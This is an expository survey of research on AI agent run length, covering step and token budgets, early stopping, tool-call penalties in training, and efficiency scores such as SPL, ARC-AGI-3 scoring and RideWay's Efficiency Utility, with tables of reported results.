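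Some retries aren't entirely the model's decision. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) describes a plugin for Google's agent toolkit that retries a failed tool up to three times and gives the model guidance on the error. If a request went through but its confirmation got lost, an agent that retries blindly may make the same booking or payment twice. The airline agent in the first section avoided this risk by checking before it resent its request.

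## Experiments with step limits and incentives for shorter runs

Some experiments change the length of the run, whereas fault injection changes the tools and lets the agent decide how long to continue. Researchers raise or lower the step limit, tell the agent to check again, stop it early, or reward it for finishing sooner, then measure whether it succeeds more often. Simply comparing long runs with short ones can be misleading because a hard task can both lengthen a run and make it fail. If the same agent attempts the same tasks under two limits, differences between tasks can't explain a difference in success.

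Raising a step limit affects only the runs that would have reached it. An agent that finishes in 12 steps under a limit of 30 will usually finish in about 12 under a limit of 100. Some researchers therefore estimate the effect of lower limits from one set of recorded runs instead of running the agent again at each limit. *SWE-smith* (2025) does this for a coding agent with a limit of 75 steps, assuming that a run that succeeded in 40 steps would have failed under any limit below 40.

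That assumption fails if agents adapt to their limit. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) found that agents with a limit of 120 commands tended to explore until the budget ran out and submit nothing. The study added a running count of the commands used so that the agent could see how many it had left.

### Larger token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how agents' success changes with larger token budgets. *More compute, more capability*, from July 2026, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of AISI's own short hacking tasks were solved only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. No model completed a longer exercise, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30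 million tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, give the details. Six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 attempted tasks from five public benchmarks. When the conversation got too long, the scaffold replaced older parts with a summary. The table shows how much the average score rose when the budget went beyond what evaluators typically allow:

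| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
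| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks are consistent with the 25% figure, because typical budgets on those benchmarks are already large. On SWE-Bench Pro, 16 million tokens is about 250 turns. The FrontierMath figure is rough because it comes from only 12 problems.

McFadyen and colleagues call a curve flat if the last doubling of tokens adds less than about 0.3 points, a rate of one point per tenfold increase. By that standard, all six models levelled off on HealthBench within the typical 16,000 tokens, while all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early and most of the newer ones kept improving. An earlier AISI post describes the same change over time, reporting that older models struggled to keep track of their progress or recover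 from failures, so a bigger budget mostly made them more expensive.

The scoring favours long runs, though. An agent could submit up to 999 answers, and the run counted as a success if any of them was correct, so the curves could never fall. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, success rates dropped on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

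Resubmitting helped more when the agent learned whether its last answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25.2 points with that feedback and 9.3 without it. The models had no tools on this benchmark or on HealthBench, so they used the extra tokens for reasoning and new answers, not for exploring an environment.

Budgets also affect time horizons, which measure task difficulty in human time. On AISI's hacking tasks, one recent model's 80% horizon rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. The model had the same planning ability in both cases, but the smaller budget cut off its attempts at the longest tasks.

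Higher limits don't always help this much. *Codoku* (2026) tests coding agents on puzzles in which they fill gaps in a program. With its limits doubled to two hours, $30 and 256 requests, GPT 5.6 Sol solved only eight more of 54 cases.

### More actions or more thought

Token budgets don't distinguish between an agent that acts more and one that thinks more before each action. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai et al., 2025) compared the two on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. The agent, based on the small open model Gemma 3 12B, could take up to 30 steps on tasks that mostly needed about six. Whenever the agent declared a task finished, a prompt told it to think again, and it could then continue.

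These prompts lengthened the runs and raised the success rate from about 23% to at least 28%. Using a similar number of tokens for longer reasoning, or for choosing between several candidate actions at each step, raised it by less than three points. The test had only 62 tasks, so a five-point increase is about three more tasks solved.

In one run, the agent had to change an address. It declared the task finished when the right address appeared on the page, but when prompted to check, it responded that it still had to edit the record. The agent changed its decision in about a quarter of cases after the first prompt. Repeated prompts sometimes led it to replace correct answers with wrong ones, and the success rate fell on map tasks.

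In *Interaction Scaling*, Li and Shi (2026) found that acting had a similar advantage on hard coding tasks with a fixed token budget. Gains from longer reasoning and repeated sampling levelled off, while agents that ran their program, saw how it behaved and revised it kept improving. The best setup reached a 100% pass rate.

The extra steps help only if they can reveal the fault. When Li and Shi had a vision model check figures from screenshots, it rated 14 of 15 visibly broken figures as perfect. An agent relying on that check would have taken more steps without getting a better result.

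Reflection steps, which bring no new observations, made little difference in *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025). A GPT-4.1 agent scored 55.8% on 165 questions from GAIA. It scored 55.2%, one question lower, when it reflected after every step, and 56.4% when it reflected only after steps that a judge had scored very low. Choosing the best of four separate attempts raised the original 55.8% to 63.0%.

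### Budgets that agents use badly

An agent may also have plenty of steps and use them badly. In the theory section, a simple script beat GPT-5 at searching a tree for rewards with the same number of queries. JafariRaviz and colleagues also tested a task in which the model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve. The curve has one tall, narrow peak and several lower ones, and the score is the highest value found divided by the curve's maximum.

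GPT-5 averaged 85% with 36 queries and 72% with 48, while the script for this task improved from 94% to 97%. The score counts only the best value, so extra queries can't lower it by themselves. GPT-5 knew its budget from the start and may have spread its queries differently when it had more of them, or the drop may be due to chance.

On the tree, GPT-5 did much better when JafariRaviz and colleagues divided the same 48 queries among separate runs and kept the best result:

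| Runs | Queries per run | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 63% |
| 2 | 24 | 74% |
| 3 | 16 | 78% |
| 4 | 12 | 94% |

Splitting one run into several provably can't beat an ideal single run, because the single run could make all the same queries. GPT-5's single runs were far from ideal because it tended to commit to one branch, and each fresh start gave it another chance to pick a good one. Splitting didn't help everywhere. On a logic puzzle, GPT-5 scored 78% with one run and 76% with four.

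Summaries also helped, as Park and colleagues' running summary of a map had helped GPT-4.1. In the curve task, the small model Qwen2.5-7B reached 33% of the maximum with its full history and 62% when a summary replaced the history every eight queries. The summary listed the parts of the curve that the model had not tested and included a question about whether it was stuck near a low peak. The summary added no new information, so the model had failed to use information already in its history.

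### Carrying lessons forward

Web research agents have a similar problem. *RE-TRAC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to check whether agents that answered BrowseComp questions wrongly had planned a line of search and never followed it. GPT-5 found this in 93.0% of the failed runs by GLM-4.7, 92.7% by DeepSeek-V3.2 and 83.4% by Tongyi-DeepResearch.

The percentages would be more informative alongside a figure for successful runs, because an agent that plans five searches and finds the answer on the second also reasonably leaves three unexplored. In a failed run, the forgotten search might or might not have led to the answer.

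RE-TRAC gives the agent several rounds and passes a structured summary from each one to the next. The summary contains:

- the best answer so far and the reasoning behind it;
- the evidence, with its sources and what the agent has verified;
- open questions, failed attempts and searches that the agent planned but didn't make.

The next round starts with the original question and this summary instead of the full history. Zhu and colleagues compared eight rounds with a vote among eight separate attempts, in which each answer counted in proportion to the model's confidence in it. These are the percentages of 300 BrowseComp questions that each model answered correctly:

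| Model | One attempt | Vote among eight | Eight RE-TRAC rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 25.7% | 46.7% | 46.8% |
| o3 | 54.9% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 64.7% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45.3% | 57.0% | 60.8% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37.7% | 48.0% | 60.7% |

For o4-mini and o3, RE-TRAC is hardly more accurate than the vote, but it mainly saves work. In the analysis of o3, it used about half the tokens and tool calls of eight separate attempts, because each round needed fewer calls than the one before. The agent repeats less work this way, but eight rounds still take far more calls than one attempt.

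A summary can also keep the agent on its previous line of search, as happened in an early version when o3 relied too heavily on its notes. Zhu and colleagues then told it to judge whether the summary was useful and to search as widely as possible. With that instruction, accuracy rose from 56.1% in the first round to 71.7% in the eighth, compared with 68.9% without it. Almost half of the improvement came in the second round.

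RE-TRAC starts each round from the beginning. *Travel Back to Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents ReTRAIL, which lets an agent return to an earlier point in the same task. When the agent decides it is on a bad path, it chooses an earlier state and writes a short note on what it has learned. The software restores that state, and the agent continues with its note and its earlier progress intact.

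Ye and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B to do this. They rewarded a note according to how much further the agent got after going back than it had got on the path it abandoned. All the results below come from the same budget of 60 model calls, including those for writing notes:

| Task | No going back | Going back allowed | Up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineSweeper | 58.8% | 63.5% | 95.3% |
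| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 76.6% | 87.5% | 93.7% |
| ALFWorld | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.5% |
| ScienceWorld | 56.7% | 62.0% | 71.2% |

In the last column, the agent could also recover after a failure that would normally end the run, such as stepping on a mine. Part of that gain comes from using calls that would have gone unused if the run had ended.

The ability to go back was little use to an agent that hadn't been trained to use it. An agent trained with GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method, solved 54.6% of the MineSweeper boards without this ability and 51.6% with it. The notes also helped ReTRAIL's agent, whose success rate with three attempts fell from 95.3% to 69.7% when it got the raw record of the abandoned path instead of a note.

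ReTRAIL also shortened successful runs while the agent explored more. Ye and colleagues compared it with LaMer, which learns from earlier attempts but starts each new one from the beginning. On MineSweeper, the median successful run took 53 actions with LaMer and 40 with ReTRAIL, while the median number of different states visited rose from 11 to 14. On Sokoban, the median successful run fell from 48.5 actions to 37.

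These tasks are simulations that software can restore exactly. An airline agent can't restore a cancelled ticket like that, but it could still carry a note about its mistake into the next attempt.

### Missing information in the request

A run may also be long because the request left out information. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) gave the model Kimi K3 different descriptions of the same five software bugs. The fullest had eight sections, including requirements, edge cases and examples of correct behaviour. The shortest described only what the user needed, in plain prose. The experiment had 2,700 runs, with 12 descriptions of each bug, three levels of reasoning effort and 15 repeats of each combination.

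Cutting the full description down to plain prose raised token use by 29.7% and the number of turns needed to succeed by 16.4%. Both rose on all five tasks, and token use more than doubled on one. The change had no measurable effect on how often the agent solved the tasks. The model, scaffold and tasks were the same, so differences in planning ability can't explain the longer runs. With only the plain prose, the agent had to work out for itself the information that the full description contained.

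Concrete examples of correct behaviour were the most useful single section. Removing them increased the number of turns by 7.0%, while removing the general success criteria made no measurable difference. A short request can also be informative. The cheapest of the 12 descriptions simply stated the fix. Among the other 11, the raw output of the failing tests, which shows exactly what has to work, was the cheapest on four of the five tasks at low reasoning effort.

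Removing the examples increased turns by 20.1% at low reasoning effort but only 2.1% at the highest. Four of the five bugs were easy for Kimi K3, which fixed them in at least 98% of runs. On harder tasks, missing information might reduce success as well as lengthen runs.

### Stopping when the work is done

An agent can also continue after it has solved the task. *Termination Lag* (2026) measured this for five models on three coding benchmarks. In its main settings, a median of 35–60% of the steps in a solved run came after the first correct patch (set of code changes). Agents spent these steps mostly on verification and exploration, and later edits sometimes broke the fix.

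The agent didn't know that its patch was correct, so we can't call all of that work waste. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked instead at what happens after an agent sees its own tests pass. They replayed recorded runs and scored the patch at each point with tests hidden from the agent. This let them compare stopping early with how the same run ended.

After its first passing test, Qwen3.6-27B typically ran 18 more commands, mostly further tests, new test scripts and tidying up. These commands accounted for 42% of the cost of those runs with the mini-SWE-agent scaffold and 66% with SWE-agent. With mini-SWE-agent, the model submitted the patch it already had at the first passing test in 80–87% of the runs.

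Yang and colleagues' main rule stops a run once the tests have passed twice on the same patch. In a replication on 386 new runs, the rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the success rate by 1.0 percentage point. They had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points, but they couldn't rule out a larger one from the data.

The change in success from stopping early equals −*r* × *u* × *δ*, where:

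- *r* is the share of runs that the rule stops;
- *u* is the share of stopped runs in which the agent would later have changed its patch;
- *δ* is the share of those changes that would have fixed a wrong patch, minus the share that would have broken a correct one.

Suppose a rule stops 60% of runs and *δ* is 10%. Success falls by 0.6 points if the agent would have changed its patch in 10% of the stopped runs, and by 2.4 points if it would have done so in 40%. The real scaffolds showed a similar difference. SWE-agent changed its patch in 40% of stopped runs, and stopping early lowered its success by 2.8 points. For mini-SWE-agent, the figures were 10% and 0.3 points.

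For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, later changes broke more patches than they repaired, so stopping early helped. Extra steps can therefore help one agent and harm another. Perfectly choosing when to stop at a passing test could have saved at most 25% of the cost with mini-SWE-agent and 57% with SWE-agent without lowering success.

*EET* (2026) combines early stopping with records of past tasks. With GPT-5-mini, it cut mini-SWE-agent's model calls by 8% and raised its success rate from 55.6% to 56.6%. The agent also gets advice from the records, so stopping early may not explain the improvement.

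### Training under step limits

Limits during training can change how an agent behaves later, when it has more room. Shen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B by letting it attempt web tasks and learn from its successful runs. They tried a fixed limit of 10 steps, a fixed limit of 30, and a limit that rose from 10 to 30 during training. These are the success rates on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on real websites:

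| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 55.8% |
| Limit of 10 steps | 59.1% |
| Limit of 30 steps | 45.2% |
| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% |

With the 10-step limit, the agent took fewer steps as training went on. With the 30-step limit, it soon drifted into aimless exploration, took many more steps and did worse than before training. With the rising limit, its runs got shorter and then longer, and its success rate grew. Runs ended up longer under both the 30-step and rising limits, but only the agent trained with the rising limit learned to use the extra steps.

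In one task, the agent had to find the baking temperature for a highly rated apple pie. Early in training, it kept retrying the first recipe it had found, even under a tighter step limit. Raising the limit let it return to the list and try other recipes until one met the conditions.

Shen and colleagues also counted how often the agent went back a page or started a new web search, but they reported only the combined total. These actions became rarer with the 10-step limit and more common once the rising limit reached 30. Without separate counts, we can't tell whether the short limit removed more recovery or more exploration. The agent trained with the rising limit still checked its work poorly at times. In one run, it noted that a code project dated from 2021 instead of the required 2022, then submitted it anyway.

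### Penalties on tool calls

Training can also penalise each extra tool call. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue that a uniform penalty discourages useful calls on hard questions. Their method, EAPO, has the model answer each training question 16 times, at least twice without tools, and penalises extra calls mainly on questions the model usually gets right.

The penalty multiplies an attempt's reward by *d* + (1 − *d*) × e^(−β(*c* − *c*ₘᵢₙ)), where *d* is the share of wrong attempts at the question, *c* is the number of calls in this attempt, *c*ₘᵢₙ is the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and β sets the penalty's strength. Suppose β is 0.2 and a correct attempt used four calls when the shortest correct attempt used one. If 14 of the 16 attempts were correct, the four-call attempt keeps 61% of its reward. If only two were correct, it keeps 94%.

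Chen and colleagues compared EAPO with GRPO, which has no such penalty. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average scores and numbers of tool calls were:

| Questions | Score, GRPO | Score, EAPO | Calls, GRPO | Calls, EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60.2 | 63.5 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Factual research | 46.8 | 51.6 | 2.87 | 2.08 |

The agent became more accurate and made fewer calls on factual questions, while its use of tools for mathematics barely changed. The penalty may not explain all of the improvement, because EAPO also adds attempts without tools and gives some parts of an answer more weight in training. The runs used only one to three calls per question, so they provide little evidence about tasks that need fifty.

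*Synthesize and Reward* (2026) leaves room for exploration by allowing the agent some extra calls without penalty. If the reference solution needs four calls, the agent can make six before any penalty applies. Without this allowance, the penalty would also apply to calls that gather needed information.

Neither penalty depends on what a call is for. Under either one, an airline agent that had used up its allowance would lose as much reward for confirming a cancellation as for resending a malformed request. No published study seems to have trained agents with a length penalty and then counted useful checks and pointless retries separately. Average accuracy can't show whether a penalty reduces useful checks, because an agent could make fewer of them and still score higher for other reasons.

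The closest test comes from Yang and colleagues, who fine-tuned a coding agent to stop once its tests had passed twice on the same patch. Across six training runs, costs fell by 30% and the success rate fell by 1.2 percentage points, though the effect on success is uncertain. By design, this training removes late checks but not earlier retries. The choice of stopping point mattered, because agents trained to stop at random points learned to give up.

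## Human judgements and scores that reward efficiency

A penalty on tool calls is based on the assumption that a shorter run is better even when the result is the same. There are good practical reasons to assume this. Suppose two agents both move a customer's flight to the right day, one with six tool calls and the other with thirty. The second agent costs more to run and keeps the customer waiting longer. It may also have asked for the same date three times, or made a booking and then had to cancel it. The customer and the airline would prefer the first agent, whatever the reason for the second agent's extra calls.

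Saying that the first agent plans better is a stronger claim. Poor planning could explain the 24 extra calls, but so could an awkward tool, an unclear request or bad luck. Someone can therefore accept that efficiency is part of an agent's quality and still doubt that it shows how well the agent plans.

### Slow successes at a computer

Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, describe an extreme case in which a computer-use agent successfully double-spaced two paragraphs but took 12 minutes, when the task should take a person with basic computer skills under 30 seconds. They wrote out the fewest steps a person would need for each of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and compared these with the runs of 16 agents. The leading agents took 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. The best agent succeeded on 41.4% of the tasks but scored 15.6% on a measure that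 also penalises extra steps.

The number of steps was only a rough guide to how long a user would wait. On a task to create a user account with restricted access, the agent S2 took 50 steps and more than 40 minutes. The agent GTA1 took 54 steps but almost twice as long, because at every step it generated several candidate actions and had a judge model choose between them. Late steps, which had a longer history, could also take three times as long as early ones.

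The same study gives a reason to doubt the stronger claim. In 23% of its errors, GTA1 failed at visual grounding, or finding the right place on the screen for an intended action. These errors added up to 30 steps on a single task. An agent that keeps missing the right button wastes the user's time, but its plan may be fine.

### Success weighted by path length

Researchers who build navigation agents, such as robots that find their way through a house, had to decide how to score slow successes years earlier. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, recommended a measure called success weighted by path length, or SPL. For *N* test runs, it is the average of

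*S* × *l*/max(*p*, *l*)

where *S* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *l* is the length of the shortest path to the goal, and *p* is the length of the path the agent took. A successful agent that walks 20 metres when 10 would do scores 0.5. A failed run scores 0 however short it is. The agent also has to declare that it has finished, so it gets no credit for passing the goal without noticing.

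Anderson and colleagues considered an average of 0.5 a good result in a complex building that the agent had never seen, and suggested measuring people's scores to calibrate that standard. Reliably taking the shortest path requires a map that the agent doesn't have, which is also why the careful searcher in the folder example averages only 0.34.

SPL has other faults, according to *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020): it doesn't penalise an agent for turning on the spot, and it is stricter on short paths than on long ones. A two-metre detour halves the score on a two-metre path but takes only 9% off on a 20-metre path. Applied to tool calls, the same formula would halve the score for one redundant call on a one-call task but take only 2% off on a 50-call task. Average scores on short tasks therefore aren't comparable with those on long tasks.

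The shortest path may not be what the user wants either. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) notes that a short path with tight turns can take a robot longer than a smoother, longer one. *Stay on the Path* (2019) gives an example in which the instructions describe a roundabout route. An agent that ignores them and heads straight for the goal scores a perfect 1.0, while one that follows them scores 0.17. A booking agent could similarly score higher by skipping a check the customer asked for. To prevent this, the definition of success has to include everything the customer asked for, because the length term can only make the problem worse.

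### Efficiency as a definition of intelligence

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) makes a much stronger claim, defining intelligence as efficiency in exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. The benchmark consists of small games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the aim. If people typically need *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the level score is (*h*/*a*)², capped at 1.15. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets 25%, compared with 50% under SPL, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%, compared with 10%.

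The foundation argues that this reveals which agents try everything blindly, and that taking fewer actions reduces exposure to danger. The second point depends on which actions are left out. For example, reading the fare conditions adds a step to the airline agent's run but makes an irreversible mistake less likely.

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that squaring the ratio also heavily penalizes exploration. But the people who set the reference were playing each game for the first time, so they had to explore too. An agent loses credit only if it uses more actions than a typical newcomer.

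ARC Prize first used the second-best player on each level as the reference, then switched to the median player. Its paper *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, which covers 458 participants, explains that the earlier reference rewarded luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice before they could know the best path, and the wrong choice made the lowest action count impossible to achieve.

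Agents improved quickly on this measure. The best frontier model scored 0.5% when the benchmark launched in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that the model scored 62.7% at its highest reasoning effort with a standard scaffold, and 98.6% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. With the second scaffold, it used fewer actions than the human reference on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

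These scores are some evidence of planning, since blind search would have taken far more actions. But the same model gained 36 points when its scaffold changed, so its lower score partly reflected what it could remember.

ARC Prize had also expected agents to need many more actions than people to finish games, but once a frontier model understood a game, it generally needed about as many as a person. A low score may therefore mean that the agent never worked out the rules, rather than that it planned badly once it knew them. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* goes further and claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs results on the benchmark. The action count also excludes reasoning and any tool calls that don't affect the game, so searching through possible moves while reasoning doesn't add to an agent's count.

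### Scoring the evidence an agent collects

Most tool-use tasks have no map or human players to supply a reference. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, propose a measure that needs neither. Each tool call, with its input and result, counts as one piece of evidence. After the run, a language model picks out the smallest set of evidence needed to reach the final answer. Efficiency is the size of that set divided by the total number of pieces. An agent that makes five calls and needs only three of the results scores 0.6.

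A run can score 1 and still be longer than necessary. If an agent finds a city's population by looking up each district's population and adding up the figures, it needs every result, even though one search might have given the total. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't find the shortest possible run, and argue that finding it without a reference solution would be extremely hard.

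The judges were tested on correct runs with unnecessary steps inserted. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 94.6% of steps correctly with the structured list of evidence and 86.1% when it judged the whole run without the list. The inserted steps included calls that double-checked information the agent already had, so the measure treats this kind of verification as waste by design.

Kim and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy may not be equally good. For example, on GTA, a benchmark of tool-use tasks with images, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-7B had similar accuracy (37.4% and 39.0%), but in successful runs Llama's efficiency was 77.8% and Qwen's was 90.3%.

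They also measured efficiency in failed runs, because looking only at successes could give a biased picture. These figures are averages over four judges:

| Model | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.4% | 91.0% |
| o3-mini | 93.8% | 88.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3% | 84.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.8% | 77.2% |
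| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.2% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.2% | 45.4% |
| Mistral 7B | no successes | 95.2% |

Failed runs were less efficient than successful ones for all eight models that had any successes. Kim and colleagues conclude that an agent becomes less likely to reach the right answer as it uses more unnecessary tools. But the successes and failures come from different tasks, so task difficulty could again explain the link. It is also unclear which evidence is "necessary" for a wrong answer.

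Mistral 7B has the highest figure in the failure column because it tended to stop as soon as it decided it couldn't continue, so it had collected almost nothing that could be wasted.

In one of Kim and colleagues' case studies, it is hard to tell caution from waste. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-72B both answered a question correctly, but GPT-4.1 made another tool call after it had already found the key name, "Regency Cafe". Kim and colleagues count that call as unnecessary. They also found that GPT-4.1's reasoning was supported by its evidence slightly more often than Qwen's (97.8% of steps against 95.1%). Making extra calls may help GPT-4.1 avoid unsupported claims, though a single case isn't enough to establish that.

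### Human judgements of ride bookings

A judge model may not label the same steps as wasteful as a person would. *RideWay* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used human judgements to set the penalty for extra steps. Its benchmark has 58 Chinese-language tasks in which an agent books rides for a simulated customer, with 26 tools for jobs such as finding an address, estimating a journey time or cancelling a ride. Each of 24 models attempted every task three times, and a panel of three other models judged whether each run had succeeded. A human agreed with the panel on 90.7% of a sample of 75 runs.

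To set the reference lengths, people took the agent's place, talking to the same simulated customer and using the same tools. Each task's reference was their median number of tool calls and median number of turns, where a turn is one message to the customer. The references ranged from 3 to 22 tool calls and from 3 to 23 turns. They include some necessary exploration, because people had to find out what the customer wanted during the conversation.

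Han and colleagues call their score Efficiency Utility. A failed run scores 0, and a successful run scores

0.8838^*c* × 0.7829^*t*

where *c* is the number of tool calls above the reference and *t* is the number of turns above it. A run at or below both references scores 1. Each excess call takes about 12% off the remaining score, and each excess turn takes about 22% off.

The two factors come from 320 comparisons on 44 of the tasks. Annotators read two successful runs on the same task and chose the more efficient one, or called a tie, without seeing the counts or the models' names. Han and colleagues then gave each run a cost, *C* = *ac* + *bt*, and assumed that an annotator prefers run 1 to run 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^(*C*₁ − *C*₂)). Fitting this model to the choices, with a slight adjustment to keep the values small, gave *a* = 0.1235 and *b* = 0.2448. The factors in the score are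 e^(−*a*) and e^(−*b*).

With these values, a run at the reference length has a 56% chance of being preferred to a run with one excess turn, and a 77% chance of being preferred to one with five. An excess turn counts against a run about twice as much as an excess call. This makes sense because the customer has to read and answer a message but may never notice a tool call.

Three successful runs show what the score measures:

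| Task | Excess calls | Excess turns | What the agent did | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride to a McDonald's | 18 | 0 | made five searches based on wrong guesses before using the destination it had, and retried bookings | 0.11 |
| Airport pickup | 1 | 7 | asked for the same address three times after the customer had twice told it to handle things | 0.16 |
| Errand with three stops, then the airport | 4 | 6 | asked again for a flight number after the customer had told it to decide, then cancelled and rebooked the first ride | 0.14 |

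The errand, for example, scores 0.8838⁴ × 0.7829⁶, or about 0.14. All three agents were wasteful in different ways, and their scores are close together. The score also treats all tool calls alike. Cancelling a ride could leave the customer without a car, while an extra address search is harmless, yet each lowers the score by the same 12%.

A score of 0.11 doesn't mean that the McDonald's run is 11% as good as a perfect one, because annotators said only which of two runs was more efficient, not by how much. In this kind of model, the size of the penalties depends on how consistent the annotators are. If they had always preferred the run with fewer excess turns, the fitted penalty would have been much larger, and every run with an excess turn would have scored lower. The ratio between the two penalties is more meaningful than the scores.

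Annotators were also told to ignore tone and politeness and judge only whether the agent took avoidable detours. The results therefore show what people consider efficient, but a customer might still prefer a slower agent for other reasons.

### What the scores add to success rates

Models with the same success rate could differ in efficiency. On the 14 tasks that Han and colleagues kept for testing, GPT-5.5 (without extended reasoning) and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 88.1% of runs, but GPT-5.5's successful runs averaged 0.80 on the score and Claude's averaged 0.69. Of 496 successful runs in the comparisons, only 10.3% had no excess calls or turns.

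Han and colleagues' clearest example of a successful but inefficient model is less convincing. MiMo v2.5 Pro had the highest success rate across all 58 tasks, 87.4%, but ranked tenth on Efficiency Utility. However, the efficiency ranking uses only the 14 test tasks, where MiMo succeeded in 78.6% of runs and six models did better. Its successful runs scored about 0.75 on average, better than Claude's. Much of its drop in rank therefore comes from failing more often on those tasks.

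Across the 24 models, success rate and Efficiency Utility on the 14 tasks had a correlation of 0.96. Since every failure scores 0, the combined score varied mostly because success did. The uncertainty intervals of every two neighbouring models in the ranking overlap.

### When only the tool calls differ

Han and colleagues tested the score on 80 new comparisons from the 14 test tasks. In 75 of them, the annotator preferred one of the runs:

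| Difference between the two runs | Pairs | Score agrees with annotator |
|---|---|---|
| More than three excess turns | 41 | 100% |
| One to three excess turns | 12 | 58.3% |
| Only tool calls | 22 | 50.0% |
| All pairs | 75 | 78.7% |

When two runs differed at all in their number of turns, the score agreed with the annotator 90.6% of the time, but nearly all of that agreement came from pairs with a large difference. When only tool calls differed, the score did no better than chance. The annotator chose the run with fewer calls 11 times and the one with more calls 11 times.

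When a second annotator judged 23 such pairs, the two annotators agreed on 78.3% of them, which suggests that people judge extra tool calls fairly consistently. The score agreed with one annotator on 52.2% of the pairs and with the other on 60.9%. People therefore notice something in these runs that the number of calls doesn't capture.

Han and colleagues looked at the 11 pairs in which the annotator preferred the run with more calls, and found that the extra calls in every pair mostly checked or protected something. One customer asked for a male driver and a non-smoking car, then changed the time of the ride. The run with five calls dropped these requests, while the run with ten applied them again to both bookings. Another customer wanted a sightseeing tour with several stops. The preferred run had 28 calls and the other had 20. In the preferred run, 18 of the 28 calls compared travel times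 between stops before the agent chose a route.

In the first example, the shorter run arguably shouldn't have counted as a success, because the customer didn't get the ride they asked for. In the second, both runs may have met the request, but the longer one gave the agent better grounds for its choice of route. Counting excess calls doesn't distinguish this kind of exploration from five wrong guesses about a McDonald's.

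The fitted penalties also made little difference to the predictions. The fitted score agreed with annotators on 78.7% of the 75 pairs, compared with 77.3% for the unweighted sum of excess calls and excess turns. Comparing turns first and using tool calls only to break ties gave 80.0%. With so few pairs, these differences are too small to tell the methods apart.

### Four objections to efficiency scores

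A score based on length alone would reward an agent that gives up immediately. SPL and Efficiency Utility avoid this by scoring every failure as zero. Measuring efficiency only in successful runs also avoids it, but creates another problem.

Suppose a benchmark has ten easy tasks and ten hard ones. Agent A completes the easy tasks at the reference length and gives up on the hard ones. Agent B completes all twenty but takes twice the reference length on the hard ones. If we divide the reference length by the actual length and average over successes, A scores 1 and B scores 0.75. B scores lower only because it solved the tasks that A abandoned. For this reason, Han and colleagues do not rank models by the efficiency of their successes.

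If failures count as zero, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.75, which is fairer, but the average no longer shows how A failed. If researchers report failed runs separately, as Kim and colleagues do, readers can see whether an agent fails after two calls or after fifty. Abhyankar and colleagues also penalise inefficiency separately for successes and failures.

A third objection is that nobody knows the shortest run for most tasks. Human references solve much of this problem, but it matters how people produced them. Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the fewest steps from verified solutions, so an agent that has to look for the right menu will take more steps than the minimum even if it searches well. RideWay's annotators and the ARC-AGI-3 players had to explore for themselves.

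In the folder example, changing the reference from a single look to the careful searcher's average of 4.5 looks, and giving shorter runs a score of 1, raises the careful searcher's average score from 0.34 to 0.86 and the forgetful searcher's from 0.30 to 0.70. A reference that includes necessary exploration therefore makes it easier to tell good searching from bad.

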